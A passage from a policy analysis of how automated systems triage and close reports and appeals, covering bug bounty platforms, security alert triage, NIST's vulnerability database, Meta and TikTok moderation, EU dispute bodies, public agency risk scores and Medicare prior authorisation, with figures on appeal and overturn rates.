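They are also little help to C's reporter. Intigriti lets people ask for an update every 30 days and escalate a report that has stalled for much longer than expected, but it warns that less serious flaws may wait longer. C's reporter could ask every month and learn only that C has not been rejected, not whether anyone will ever read it.

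### Decisions before a report enters the queue

HackenProof, another bounty platform, offers clients human triage, AI triage or a hybrid. Its *Managed Vulnerability Triage Services* promises that "no decision ships without review" only for the hybrid. In the AI version, software looks for duplicates, screens out spam and makes a first estimate of severity. A reporter's chance of having a human read their report may therefore depend on which service the client bought.

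Some decisions take effect before a report is submitted. Immunefi, for example, offers a tool that checks a researcher's draft and warns them if it is likely to be a duplicate. The warning could prompt B's reporter to explain B's root cause more clearly and so prevent a wrong merge. But if it leads them to give up, Immunefi has no report to reconsider and may have no record that anyone found B. A spammer could also keep rewording a draft until the warning disappeared.

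Apple's experience shows the risk of limiting reports without looking at their contents. TechSpot, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that Apple had capped how many reports each researcher could have open at once. Researchers who reached the cap had to wait 30 days before filing again, although they could request a higher quota at any time.

Bynario, a seven-person security company, reported eight exploits to Apple in 2025. In 2026 it used ChatGPT to find more than 50 in three weeks. When it tried to report five of them, the cap on reports initially blocked it. One was CVE-2026-43760, a flaw in Mac screen-sharing software that let a user who had logged in remotely read protected files and then take complete control of the computer. The exploit was worth up to $200,000 on the black market.

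The cap on open reports stopped Bynario before Apple could assess this flaw, so Apple had not misjudged it. The only appeal Apple offered was a request for a higher quota, which concerned Bynario's reliability and not the danger to Mac users. That makes some sense, since Apple cannot assess a flaw it has not seen. But reports count toward the cap until Apple closes them, so a careful researcher can reach the cap because Apple is slow.

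Apple later contacted Bynario. Apple could avoid a repeat without reading more reports in total by letting researchers swap a new report for one of their own still in the queue. Bynario would then have had to decide which of its reports mattered most, something it knew far more about than Apple did. Researchers who exaggerated a new flaw to swap it in would only delay their own other reports.

Other organisations restrict people according to their record. Node.js, a project that makes widely used server software, requires a HackerOne signal of at least 1.0 (*New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports*, 2026). Since February 19, researchers with no signal have had to contact its security team through a chat service instead, which at least gives newcomers a way to report a serious flaw.

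Bugcrowd introduced 30-day suspensions for anyone who submits ten invalid reports in a row, after its queue grew by 334% in three weeks. Triagers are very unlikely to make ten consecutive mistakes, but wrongly rejecting one valid report would suspend a researcher whose previous nine were invalid. Banned researchers cannot use Bugcrowd's request feature. If that rule covers temporary suspensions, the researcher could not use the feature to contest the tenth decision until the suspension ended.

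### Alerts in security operations centres

A security operations centre monitors an organisation's computers for signs of attack. Its software might raise an alert when somebody logs in from two countries within an hour, or when a laptop starts encrypting thousands of files. Most alerts turn out to be harmless, and analysts increasingly let AI investigate and close them.

The people affected rarely know that an alert exists. If the software dismisses a real attack on a hospital, patients may lose their privacy or have their treatment delayed, and they have nothing to appeal. If it mistakes an employee's unusual but legitimate work for an attack, the employee may lose access to their account but can call the IT department. Employees who report suspicious emails are most like B's reporter, since they have seen the message and can object if the software marks it safe.

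Challenges therefore have to come mainly from analysts. They can usually reopen an alert, but they have little reason to look at one the AI has closed until something else goes wrong. A second alert from the same computer might lead them back to it, or they might find it while investigating a data theft weeks later. By then, reopening the alert helps explain the attack but does not prevent it.

In *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)*, Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette (2025) describe a system that learned from analysts' past decisions and closed harmless alerts automatically. Over six months in a working operations centre, it reduced the number of alerts analysts saw by 61%, with a false negative rate of 1.36%. This rate is usually defined as the share of malicious alerts that a system classes as harmless.

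At such a rate, if a centre received a million alerts, of which 1% were malicious, the system would miss 136 of the 10,000 malicious alerts. Whether this is acceptable depends partly on how the misses are distributed. Most attacks set off several alerts, so missing one may do no harm if the misses are scattered at random. But if they are concentrated in one quiet type of attack, the centre could overlook that attack every time.

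A random audit works well for wrong merges but would be a poor way to find malicious alerts that the system had closed. Only about one in 4,500 of the 610,000 closed alerts would be malicious, so an analyst who checked 1,000 at random would have about an 80% chance of finding none. Checking the alerts on which the software had the lowest confidence would be more productive, as would staging harmless test attacks to see whether the software dismissed them.

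If analysts had always dismissed a certain type of attack as harmless, software trained on their decisions would learn to do the same, and comparing its decisions with theirs would show no error. Test attacks avoid this problem because the people who stage them know the right answer.

Companies rarely publish the share of AI-dismissed alerts that analysts later reopen. They more often publish figures for accuracy, speed or the number of alerts removed. Elastic, for example, reports that it raised the accuracy of its own AI alert triage from 60% to 92%. An accuracy figure needs context, because if only 2% of a centre's alerts were real attacks, software that dismissed every alert would be 98% accurate. The share of dismissed alerts reopened would be more informative, but a low share could mean either that the AI was right or that nobody checked.

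### The National Vulnerability Database

Organisations that run public vulnerability databases also have to choose which entries to examine. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the National Vulnerability Database, which adds information to entries in the CVE catalogue, such as a severity score and a list of affected products. Many companies rely on this information to find vulnerable software on their own systems. NIST analysed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025 and still could not keep up.

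Since April 2026, NIST has given priority to three groups of entries:

- vulnerabilities that attackers are known to be using, which it aims to analyse within one business day
- vulnerabilities in software that the federal government uses
- vulnerabilities in "critical software", as defined by a 2021 executive order on cybersecurity.

Other vulnerabilities still appear in the database, but NIST does not schedule them for analysis. Anyone can email NIST to request analysis of one of them. Staff review the requests and schedule the work as resources allow.

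NIST's choice of which flaws to analyze is more open to challenge than a report's place in a private bounty queue. The criteria are public, so people can argue that NIST has misapplied them, and they can request analysis of flaws they did not discover. A hospital could ask for analysis of a flaw in a medical device even if no federal agency uses the device. The library's users could request analysis of C once it has a CVE number.

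But NIST has not promised to answer requests by a set date, and its priorities reflect American government needs. A flaw in accounting software used mainly by small businesses in Brazil could wait a long time unless attackers began to exploit it. People can also only request analysis of vulnerabilities they know about. Because the software merged B into A, B has no CVE entry of its own, and its reporter would have to use the CVE dispute procedure before anyone could ask NIST to analyse it.

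## Observed practice in content moderation

HackerOne's software closes bug reports that it classifies as bad. Facebook also closes reports because nobody reviewed them in time. Much of the public evidence about this comes from the Oversight Board, which reviews a small number of moderation decisions by Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Meta funds the Board and must follow its rulings on individual posts, but not its policy recommendations.

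### Reports that expire

In 2021, a Facebook user in Iraq posted a photo of a woman with visible injuries from an assault, with a caption mocking her. The post had been up for nearly two years when another user reported it three times in February 2023. Meta closed the reports without human review. According to CYRILLA, a database of digital rights cases, Meta told the Oversight Board that it prioritizes reports for human review using several signals, including how widely a post is spreading and how serious the suspected violation is. If nobody reviews a report within 48 hours, the system closes it and the post stays up.

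Ranking posts by spread makes sense if the aim is to limit how many people see harmful ones, because removing a post that is about to reach a million people prevents more views than removing an old one. It works less well when the harm falls mostly on one person. The Iraqi post had about 20,000 views and fewer than 1,000 reactions, which is small for Facebook, but its limited reach did little to reduce the harm to the woman in the photo. If Ana reports a threat that only her neighbours have seen, her report will depend almost entirely on the software detecting how serious the threat is.

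The 48-hour limit, like the 60-day rule suggested earlier for C, gives the reporter a decision to appeal. The reporter also needs to know that nobody read the report, because someone who thinks a reviewer rejected it has less reason to try again. Appeals must go to a person, or the operator will have closed the case twice without anyone reading the report.

### Appeals that nobody read

Meta has also closed appeals without reviewing them. When the COVID-19 pandemic reduced the number of reviewers at work in early 2020, the company began closing some reviews automatically so that the remaining reviewers could focus on high-risk reports. In a 2021 case about a wrongly removed Punjabi-language post, the Oversight Board recommended that Facebook restore human review of appeals to pre-pandemic levels as soon as it safely could.

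Engadget's *Meta’s Oversight Board raises concerns over automated moderation of hate speech* describes an Instagram post from September 2020 that used a meme of the cartoon character Squidward to spread Holocaust denial. Users reported the post six times. In four of those cases, Meta's systems either found no violation or closed the report automatically. In May 2023, a user appealed the decision to leave the post up, and Meta automatically closed the appeal under its pandemic policies, which were still in place. Meta removed the post only after the Oversight Board took up the case. In January 2024, the Board ruled against Meta and asked it to confirm publicly that it had ended those policies.

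More reviewers might not have been enough, because people had read the other two reports and also found no violation. A reviewer is more likely to spot a mistake if the appeal adds new information, such as an explanation of a coded reference. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the European Commission provisionally found in October 2025 that Facebook and Instagram did not appear to let users add explanations or evidence to their appeals. Meta later offered to change how people report illegal content and challenge decisions. The Commission made those commitments binding and gave Meta four months to carry them out, according to its *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, dated November 30, 2026.

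People who lose a whole account face a similar problem, because they may not know which post to defend. TechCrunch's *Meta's oversight board says account bans lack due process, transparency* covers a 2026 Board case about permanent bans. Richard Pauwels, a retired firefighter who contacted TechCrunch, said Meta had banned his account without identifying a post and without human review.

### Checking past removals

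Meta uses both appeals and a system called High-Impact False Positive Override (HIPO) to find wrongful removals. HIPO looks for removals that are likely to be mistakes and queues them for another human check. In principle, this can correct errors that nobody appeals, and it should find more errors per hour than a random audit because reviewers start with the most doubtful cases.

However, HIPO is also short of reviewers. In January 2022, Facebook removed an Urdu-language newspaper's post reporting a Taliban announcement that girls' schools would reopen. The post entered the HIPO queue but ranked too low for anyone to reach it, and Meta restored it only after the Board chose the case. According to CYRILLA, HIPO had fewer than 50 Urdu reviewers available in mid-2022, who also had other work. The Board recommended giving HIPO more reviewers across languages.

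The post was in the same position as C, in a queue that Meta had set up to correct mistakes. Software that ranks posts by likelihood of error can show reviewers where to look, but people who write in a language with few reviewers will still wait longer, even if the ranking is accurate. The Board also asked Meta what percentage of removals under its dangerous organisations policy it reversed on appeal or second review, and Meta gave only a partial answer.

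A mistake does more damage when software repeats it. Meta keeps banks of prohibited images and automatically removes new posts that match them. Someone wrongly added a political cartoon of Colombian police beating a man to a bank. When Meta removed copies of the cartoon, 215 people appealed and 98% of them won, according to The Verge Today's *Meta facebook oversight board decisions automated image takedowns extremist groups*. Meta still left the cartoon in the bank until the Oversight Board took up the case, so the system could keep removing it.

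Restoring a post did not correct the rule that had removed it. The Board recommended that Meta reassess an image in the bank when many appeals over it succeed. If Meta had rechecked the cartoon after, say, the first five successful appeals, most of the other users probably would not have needed to appeal. Similarly, if several reporters showed that their flaws differed from A, a security team could reopen every report merged into A, including those from reporters who had not objected.

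Meta had responded to 326 Oversight Board recommendations by the end of 2025, according to *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). That number includes recommendations Meta declined, so it does not show how many the company carried out. The queue cases described here are also several years old. *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (Meta, 2026) describes how Meta is starting to use more advanced AI for enforcement, and that AI may make fewer mistakes.

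### How many decisions people appeal

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires large platforms to publish figures on their decisions and complaints. According to the European Commission, users appealed 165 million decisions internally in about two years, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, or about 50 million. Courts could have corrected far fewer. The 30% is the share of appealed decisions that platforms reversed, so it does not measure how often their decisions are wrong.

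YouTube's figures from the pandemic allow a rough calculation for a single platform. With fewer reviewers at work, YouTube relied more on software and knowingly accepted more wrongful removals. It removed 11.4 million videos worldwide between April and June 2020. Uploaders appealed fewer than 3% of the removals and won about half of those appeals:

- Share appealed: less than 3%, or at most about 340,000 videos.
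- Share reversed on appeal: less than 3% × 50% = 1.5%, or at most about 170,000 videos.

In the previous quarter, when people did more of the reviewing, uploaders won only about 25% of their appeals. The overturn rate doubled as YouTube accepted less accurate removals, so a platform can use changes in its own rate as a warning. However, the rate doesn't measure mistakes among the 97% of removals that nobody appealed. Meta estimated in January 2025 that one or two in every ten of its removals may have been mistakes. If YouTube's error rate in 2020 was that high, appeals corrected at most 15% of its errors, and perhaps only half that share.

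TikTok's more recent figures are for the EU. According to Global Dating Insights, TikTok removed about 112 million items there in the second half of 2025, and its systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review. Later checks confirmed 97.6% of the automated decisions. If the checks were representative and the remaining 2.4% were all wrong, TikTok's software wrongly removed about 2.5 million items in six months. *TikTok continues to add users in EU* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that TikTok had 189 million monthly users in the EU by August 2026, and far fewer moderators than in 2024.

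### Why platforms are hard to compare

A change in what a platform counts can look like a change in how it moderates. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) reports about 27.8 million removals in the first half of 2025. The total for the second half was four times as high, but it included comments, so the increase does not show that TikTok became four times as strict. Including comments could also raise the share of decisions made by software even if TikTok handled videos the same way, because comments are short and easy to classify.

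Platforms also differ in what they count as an appeal. Automattic's *Report Appeals* lists 161 appeals to the blogging platform Tumblr over decisions on users' reports in the first half of 2025. Tumblr approved none, rejected two and classed the other 159 as invalid. A platform that left invalid appeals out of its statistics would show two appeals instead of 161. Its median handling time could also change. Software can dismiss an invalid appeal in seconds, so a short handling time may mean that reviewers are quick or that nobody is reading the appeals.

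An accuracy rate such as TikTok's 97.6% is based on automated decisions that somebody later checked, whereas the YouTube and Commission overturn rates are based on decisions that users chose to challenge.

A better comparison comes from Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body in Dublin that settles disputes under the DSA. It uses one procedure for several platforms. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) gives these results for April 2025 to March 2026, counting only disputes in which its staff saw the content:

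| Platform | Decisions to remove a post that it overturned | Decisions to leave a post up that it overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 187 of 341 (55%) | 329 of 599 (55%) |
| Instagram | 78 of 167 (47%) | 547 of 770 (71%) |
| TikTok | 41 of 83 (49%) | 353 of 564 (63%) |
| YouTube | Not given | 121 of 227 (53%) |

Instagram's 71% does not show that it ignores more valid reports than YouTube does. Appeals Centre Europe judges each platform by that platform's own rules, so a platform with lax rules may do well. Users also chose which decisions to dispute. The centre reviews only a tiny share of the platforms' decisions. It reviewed 83 TikTok removals in a year, fewer than one for every million items TikTok removed in six months.

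### Removed posts and ignored reports

People whose posts a platform removes are defending something they made, while people whose reports it ignores want it to act on a danger to themselves or others. The second group is more like B's and C's reporters, but overall appeal statistics mostly describe the first. According to the European Commission, platforms were enforcing their own terms in 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025, and very few decisions removed content that somebody had reported as illegal.

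Tumblr's figures suggest that a platform can reject almost all appeals from people who report content, although there were only 161 appeals and some may have been nonsense. HateAid (2025), a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, tested the process between April 2024 and July 2025 by reporting illegal content to very large platforms, then using their complaint systems and outside dispute bodies. It found serious deficiencies in how the platforms applied the rules.

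People who report posts do better when they appeal to an outside body. Of the decisions it reviewed, Appeals Centre Europe overturned 63% of those to leave posts up, compared with 52% of removals. For posts left up, the rate was 70% when they had been reported as hate speech but only 31% when they had been reported as misinformation, where it is often harder to establish that a post breaks a rule.

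Three civil society groups that knew what to look for brought more than 1,000 of the roughly 2,160 reviewed disputes about posts left up. The centre ruled against the platforms in 68% of the groups' cases. One group, the Slovak association digiQ, won 84% of its cases, most of them about hate speech in Slovak that automated filters had missed or that platforms had not assessed. An ordinary user who reports one post would probably win less often.

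The groups also used their disputes to look for patterns, and the centre passed examples to the European Commission for a report on systemic risks. This is a form of the collective contestation that Balayn and colleagues suggested. Such contestation is easier in moderation than in security because anyone can usually see a post that is still up, while the library's users cannot see report B.

### Disputes won by default

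There were eleven certified dispute bodies by September 2026 (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*, 2026). They have grown quickly. Appeals Centre Europe received 43,000 disputes between October 2025 and September 2026 (Appeals Centre Europe, *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media*, 2026). It initially accepted more than 19,600 as eligible but could examine the content in only about 5,000 decisions (EconoTimes, *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases*, 2026).

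When a platform does not send the content within 30 days, the centre may rule for the user by default. The year to March 2026, which overlaps with the newer figures, shows how often this happens:

| What the user disputed | Decisions | Won by default | Content reviewed | Overturned after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A removed post | About 1,800 | About two-thirds | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| A post left up | More than 3,200 | About a third | More than 2,100 | 63% |
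| A suspended account | About 5,200 | Almost all | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| All disputes | 10,285 | 7,378 (72%) | 2,907 (28%) | 59% |

(The figure for suspended accounts is what remains after subtracting the other two types, so it includes a few disputes about pages and groups.)

Users won 88% of all decisions, but wins after someone had looked at the content made up only 17% of all decisions. People who report a post depend least on the platform's cooperation, because the centre can open the link if the post is still up. People with suspended accounts depend on it most, and platforms sometimes told the centre that they could not find the post that had led to the suspension, or sent only the user's profile description. A platform that kept a proper decision record could find the post.

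*State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports a similar pattern at User Rights, the Berlin dispute body where Eder and Russo work. In disputes over restricted content that the platform was supposed to supply, User Rights decided 66% of cases on the basis of missing information, nearly always in the user's favour. It found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of all concluded cases, but a platform's failure to send a file is not evidence that its original decision was wrong.

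The centre's overturn rate after review excludes defaults, but it can still be misleading. It rose from 59% to 74% in the newest figures, which include more than 1,000 disputes about reported scams that platforms had left up. The centre found violations in 86% of these. Without them, the rate would still have been about 71%, so scams explain only a small part of the rise. Platforms may have become less accurate, or users and organisations may have become better at choosing cases. Platforms also choose which content to send. Google supplied only two of more than 850 items the centre requested, so its findings about other platforms are better supported.

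### Whether platforms carry out the rulings

A ruling from a dispute body does not bind the platform, and User Rights found large differences in compliance. Eder and colleagues report that almost 90% of TikTok cases ended in line with User Rights' recommendation, compared with about 13% for Meta's platforms. These figures include rulings in the platform's favor, which require no change. By a stricter measure, the share of users who got what they wanted was 69% at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and less than 7% at Meta.

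TikTok's record looks worse in the reports by civil society groups. Appeals Centre Europe sent Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube more than 1,000 decisions on disputes involving them, and knew of only a handful that the platforms had carried out. In March 2026, for example, a media charity complained about a TikTok video that used AI to make a newsreader appear to say false things about the war in Ukraine. The centre ruled against TikTok, but the video was still online in mid-April. Platforms may be more willing to restore a user's post than to remove somebody else's, though the difference could also come from how each dispute body follows up its rulings.

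Many disputes could end before a ruling. At User Rights, platforms corrected their own decisions early in 35.8% of completed cases, though the share ranged from about 2% at one platform to more than half at another. An early correction helps the user more than a default win that the platform ignores, and it is much quicker than a ruling. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average to issue a decision in the year to March 2026, and a post that spreads for that long may have done nearly all its harm. The centre has since cut its turnaround time by about two weeks.

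The fee system gives platforms little reason to improve. Under the DSA, a platform must pay when it loses, but Sullivan and colleagues say that all the dispute settlement bodies now charge the platform regardless of who wins. They argue that this rewards the bodies for the number of disputes they handle instead of the quality of their decisions. It also weakens the incentive in Shavell's model, because defending a correct decision costs the platform as much as defending a wrong one. A platform can still save money by making fewer mistakes that lead to disputes, but it can do so more easily by not telling users where to take their disputes.

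Appeals Centre Europe says platforms have made no progress on telling users about dispute bodies. TikTok said in August 2025 that it expected to improve its notices by the end of the year, but it had not answered a follow-up letter sent that December by the time the centre published its report. The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, published in November 2026, lists five problem areas: these notices, fees, eligibility, the exchange of case information and the carrying out of rulings. The Commission opened a wider evaluation of the DSA on December 4 and asked for evidence on internal complaints and outside disputes, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026).

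## Observed practice in benefits and other public queues

In many public agencies, software scores a case and an official then decides what to do. Researchers have compared the scores with the decisions at several agencies, so there is better evidence on human override in agencies than at platforms or bug bounty companies. US health insurers, including those that run parts of public programmes, also have to publish figures on appeals.

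### When officials see a score

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. A call worker decides whether to open an investigation, using what the caller said and hundreds of items of administrative data about the family. Since 2016, workers have also seen a score, calculated from those data, that predicts how likely things are to go badly for the children in the coming months. The county strongly encourages an investigation when the score is very high.

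For a time, a fault made the software miscalculate some inputs, so workers saw wrong scores. This let researchers study responses to accidental mistakes, rather than planted ones like those in Bono's phishing trial. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* found that workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even if they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) notes that they could compensate because they had access to the correct records. The caller had also given them information that the software did not have.

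In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) studied four years of the hotline's decisions. Workers disagreed with the score about a third of the time. The disparity between the shares of Black and white children investigated would have been 20% if the county had followed the algorithm alone, and the workers reduced it to 9%. It is less clear whether they also made more accurate decisions. The county can see which families come back to its attention, but an investigation may itself change what happens to a family.

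Scores can also improve staff decisions. In a field experiment in child protection, *Better Together* (2025) found that giving workers a score reduced racial disproportionality in investigations of low-risk children. On this measure, the results of both studies favour combining staff and software over using either alone.

Judges did much worse in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's study of pretrial release decisions in a US city. These decisions are hard to evaluate because when a judge detains someone the algorithm would have released, nobody learns whether that person would have come back to court. The study therefore compared judges who had received similar cases. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and most did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The other 10% beat the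 algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

An agency that knew which of its reviewers were in that 10% could send them the doubtful cases. If it doesn't know, the result of an appeal may depend mainly on which reviewer hears it.

### Why a low override rate proves little

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. At the lowest scores, officers occasionally check on the woman discreetly, and at the highest they give her an alarm button. Officers may raise a score, but AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* cites a 2014 study in which they kept the system's score in 95% of cases. Officials still gave the same figure ten years later, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024).

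Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* concludes that police are in effect leaving the decision to an algorithm. Juan José López Ossorio, a psychologist who has long been in charge of Viogén, told ABC News that officers who are very experienced with the tool tend to trust it, and that it reduces bias.

The 95% figure fits either view. Suppose officers change 50 out of 1,000 scores:

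- If 50 scores were wrong, and the officers changed 45 of those and 5 correct ones, they caught 90% of the errors.
- If 50 scores were wrong, and the officers chose which ones to change at random, they caught two or three.
- If 200 scores were wrong, and every change was justified, they still missed 150.

Deaths do not settle how well VioGén ranks women by risk either. In a judicial review of 98 killings of women the system had assessed, 55 of the women had scores of negligible or low risk. Judging the ranking from this figure requires knowing what share of all assessed women get such scores. If 80% did, for example, the killing rate among the other 20% would be about three times as high, even though those women received more protection. The system could therefore rank women fairly well and still leave many of those in danger with too little protection.

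Eticas found that officers raised the software's risk scores less often when they felt overworked, according to findings reproduced by the AI Incident Database. A heavy workload does not make the software more accurate, so officers probably accepted some scores because they lacked time to review them. But the evidence is thin, and the Spanish interior ministry dismissed the audit because it rested on 31 interviews, compared with more than five million risk assessments.

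Watching what officials do when the software changes is more informative. *Risk Assessment as Policy* examined a tool that US immigration officers used when deciding whether to detain people. In June 2017 the tool stopped recommending release, so it recommended detention much more often. If officers had been judging each case independently, they would have overridden these detention recommendations far more often too, but overrides rose only slightly. Supervisors also became more likely to reverse officers' decisions to release people. The officers may have deferred to the tool, or they may have taken the change as an instruction from a new administration that wanted more detention.

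Officials may also follow a recommendation for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright found that a recommendation of leniency made judges 30–40% more likely to be lenient in marginal cases. One explanation is that judges who followed the recommendation can more easily defend their decision if the defendant commits a crime. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and the rate of pretrial misconduct hardly changed.

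The lowest override rate comes from Poland, where job centres used software from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three profiles. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that clerks changed the profile in 0.58% of cases. The foundation suggested that clerks lacked time, feared their supervisors' reaction or thought the software was objective.

Even this figure might miss some disagreement. According to HIIG, a German research institute, the clerk entered the person's answers into the computer, and one question, about the main obstacle to finding work, had 22 possible answers. A clerk who expected a bad result could choose a different answer, and this would not appear in the statistics as an override.

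The profile determined what help a person could apply for. About a third of unemployed people were in the third profile, which gave access to very little. In *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that the system shut many people out of employment programmes and deprived them of a right of appeal. The government abandoned the system after Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2018 that the law had not properly authorised the collection of the data.

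### Medicare Advantage: few appeals and many successes

Medicare is the US public health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some disabled people. More than half of its members have a Medicare Advantage plan from a private insurer. Nearly all of these plans require prior authorisation for some treatments, which means the insurer must approve them in advance. Insurers use AI in some of these reviews, but the published figures do not show which denials it influenced.

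KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) gives the most complete figures:

- Insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests, or 7.7%.
- Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, or about 470,000.
- They won at least part of what they had asked for in 80.7% of those appeals, or about 380,000.

Successful appeals therefore reversed about 9% of all denials. Nobody appealed 3.6 million of the denials. If all of those were correct, at most 9% of all denials were wrong. If they were wrong as often as the appealed ones, the figure was about 81%. The appeal data fit both possibilities, because doctors probably appeal the cases they expect to win.

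A sample that includes unappealed denials can narrow the range. In 2022 the health department's inspector general reported that 13% of a sample of denials from 2019 were for care that met Medicare's coverage rules. The overturn rate that year was over 80%. The two figures measure slightly different things, since an appeal can succeed because the doctor sends a document missing from the original request. Even so, the gap shows that an overturn rate can be a very poor estimate of the error rate.

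A 2023 lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth alleged that a tool for predicting how long patients need nursing care had a 90% error rate. The lawsuit based this figure on the share of appealed denials that were reversed, which doesn't measure the error rate across all denials.

Care after a hospital stay provides another example. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) reports newer findings from the inspector general, from which the last column follows:

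| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals won | Share of all denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |

Insurers' denials of nursing facility care had a far higher overturn rate on appeal than their other denials, but people appealed a smaller share of them. As a result, appeals reversed a similar share of all denials for each type of care. Even patients who won their appeals lost time, since an initial denial delayed care by five or six days on average.

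The insurer's incentives also affect the overturn rate. If a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and losing there can damage the plan's public quality rating. An insurer may therefore give in to the few patients who appeal even when it thinks the denial was right.

Other insurance markets have no automatic outside review. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that large insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage in 2025, compared with 47% in Medicaid plans, which cover people on low incomes, and 43% in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. The inspector general has suggested that Medicare Advantage insurers may look more closely at first appeals because they expect outside review. This would be an example of the effect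 Shavell describes, in which the possibility of reversal improves an earlier decision.

The 67% covers only standard requests to the largest insurers, and KFF weighted it by enrolment, so it does not show that appeals became less successful after 2024. Those insurers denied 12% of standard requests. They did not have to publish the number of appeals, so an insurer that reports a success rate of 0% may have rejected many appeals or received none.

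Appeals can be rare and still mostly fail. In 2022, people appealed 6.4% of prior authorisation denials in traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, and won 28.7% of those appeals. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* reports that consumers on the federal marketplace appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims that year, and that insurers upheld 66% of the denials they reviewed.

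Winning an appeal may not prevent the next denial, either. The Center for Medicare Advocacy (2026) quotes a nursing home chain owner who had helped residents appeal up to 12 times to continue their stays, "winning every time". The insurers apparently did not change the practice that led to the denials.

### WISeR

Traditional Medicare seldom required prior authorisation until January 2026, when the government started a pilot called WISeR in six states. Doctors there need advance approval for certain treatments, such as steroid injections for back pain, to be sure that Medicare will pay. Private companies use AI to help review the requests, and a clinician must review every denial.

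In Texas, about 62% of requests were approved at first and 84% after physician review, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. If the figures describe the same group of requests, physicians approved about 58% of those not approved at first. The software may send every request it cannot approve to a physician, as the bounty platforms' software sends uncertain reports to an analyst, so the 58% is not necessarily an error rate.

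A doctor who disagrees with a denial can resubmit the request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with a clinician who has relevant expertise. The *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, requires the denial letter to explain the decision in detail and describe these options, and the patient gets a copy of the letter.

A formal appeal is harder to get because the doctor must first provide the treatment, submit a claim and have Medicare deny it. Few doctors are likely to implant an expensive nerve stimulator on those terms, so a patient's right to appeal may depend on whether the doctor will risk not being paid.

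The rules also allow a company to dismiss a duplicate without medical review. A duplicate is a second request from the same doctor for the same patient and treatment, sent before the company has decided on the first. Dismissing it is much safer than merging reports A and B, because both requests concern the same thing. But if the doctor sent the second request to add a missing scan, dismissing it could leave the reviewer without that scan.

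In the first months, some people did not get the information they needed to challenge a decision. Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, describes warning letters from CMS to the contractors. On February 6, the New Jersey contractor had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter. Three weeks later, CMS wrote to the Arizona contractor after learning that it had sent no decision letters. Doctors in Washington State complained of blank or incomplete decision letters. The New Jersey and Arizona contractors blamed a rushed start and said they had fixed most of the problems.

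The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, obtained the letters and other records by suing CMS. Lena Cohen (2026) reports in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* that two of the companies denied more than 20,000 requests in three months, and that one of them, Virtix, denied more requests than it approved. One request went unanswered for 83 days, although the companies are supposed to respond within three. In Ohio, the contractor Innovaccer told CMS before the launch that it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready. A patient's chances of approval therefore depended partly on which company covered their state.

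The companies earn a share of what Medicare saves through their denials. They earn nothing for a denial reversed on resubmission or appeal, according to CMS's *WISeR Payment Methodology*. This gives them a reason to avoid wrong denials only when they expect someone to contest them. If doctors contested about one denial in ten, as in Medicare Advantage, a company would keep its payment for nearly all the others. Poor quality scores cut the payments by only 5–10%, according to EFF.

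CMS had not released comprehensive data on the WISeR pilot by June, when Representative DelBene's office (2026) published a letter from members of Congress requesting the data, including figures on appeals and overturned decisions. Without those figures, nobody outside the programme can tell whether WISeR has the same pattern of few appeals, many of them successful.

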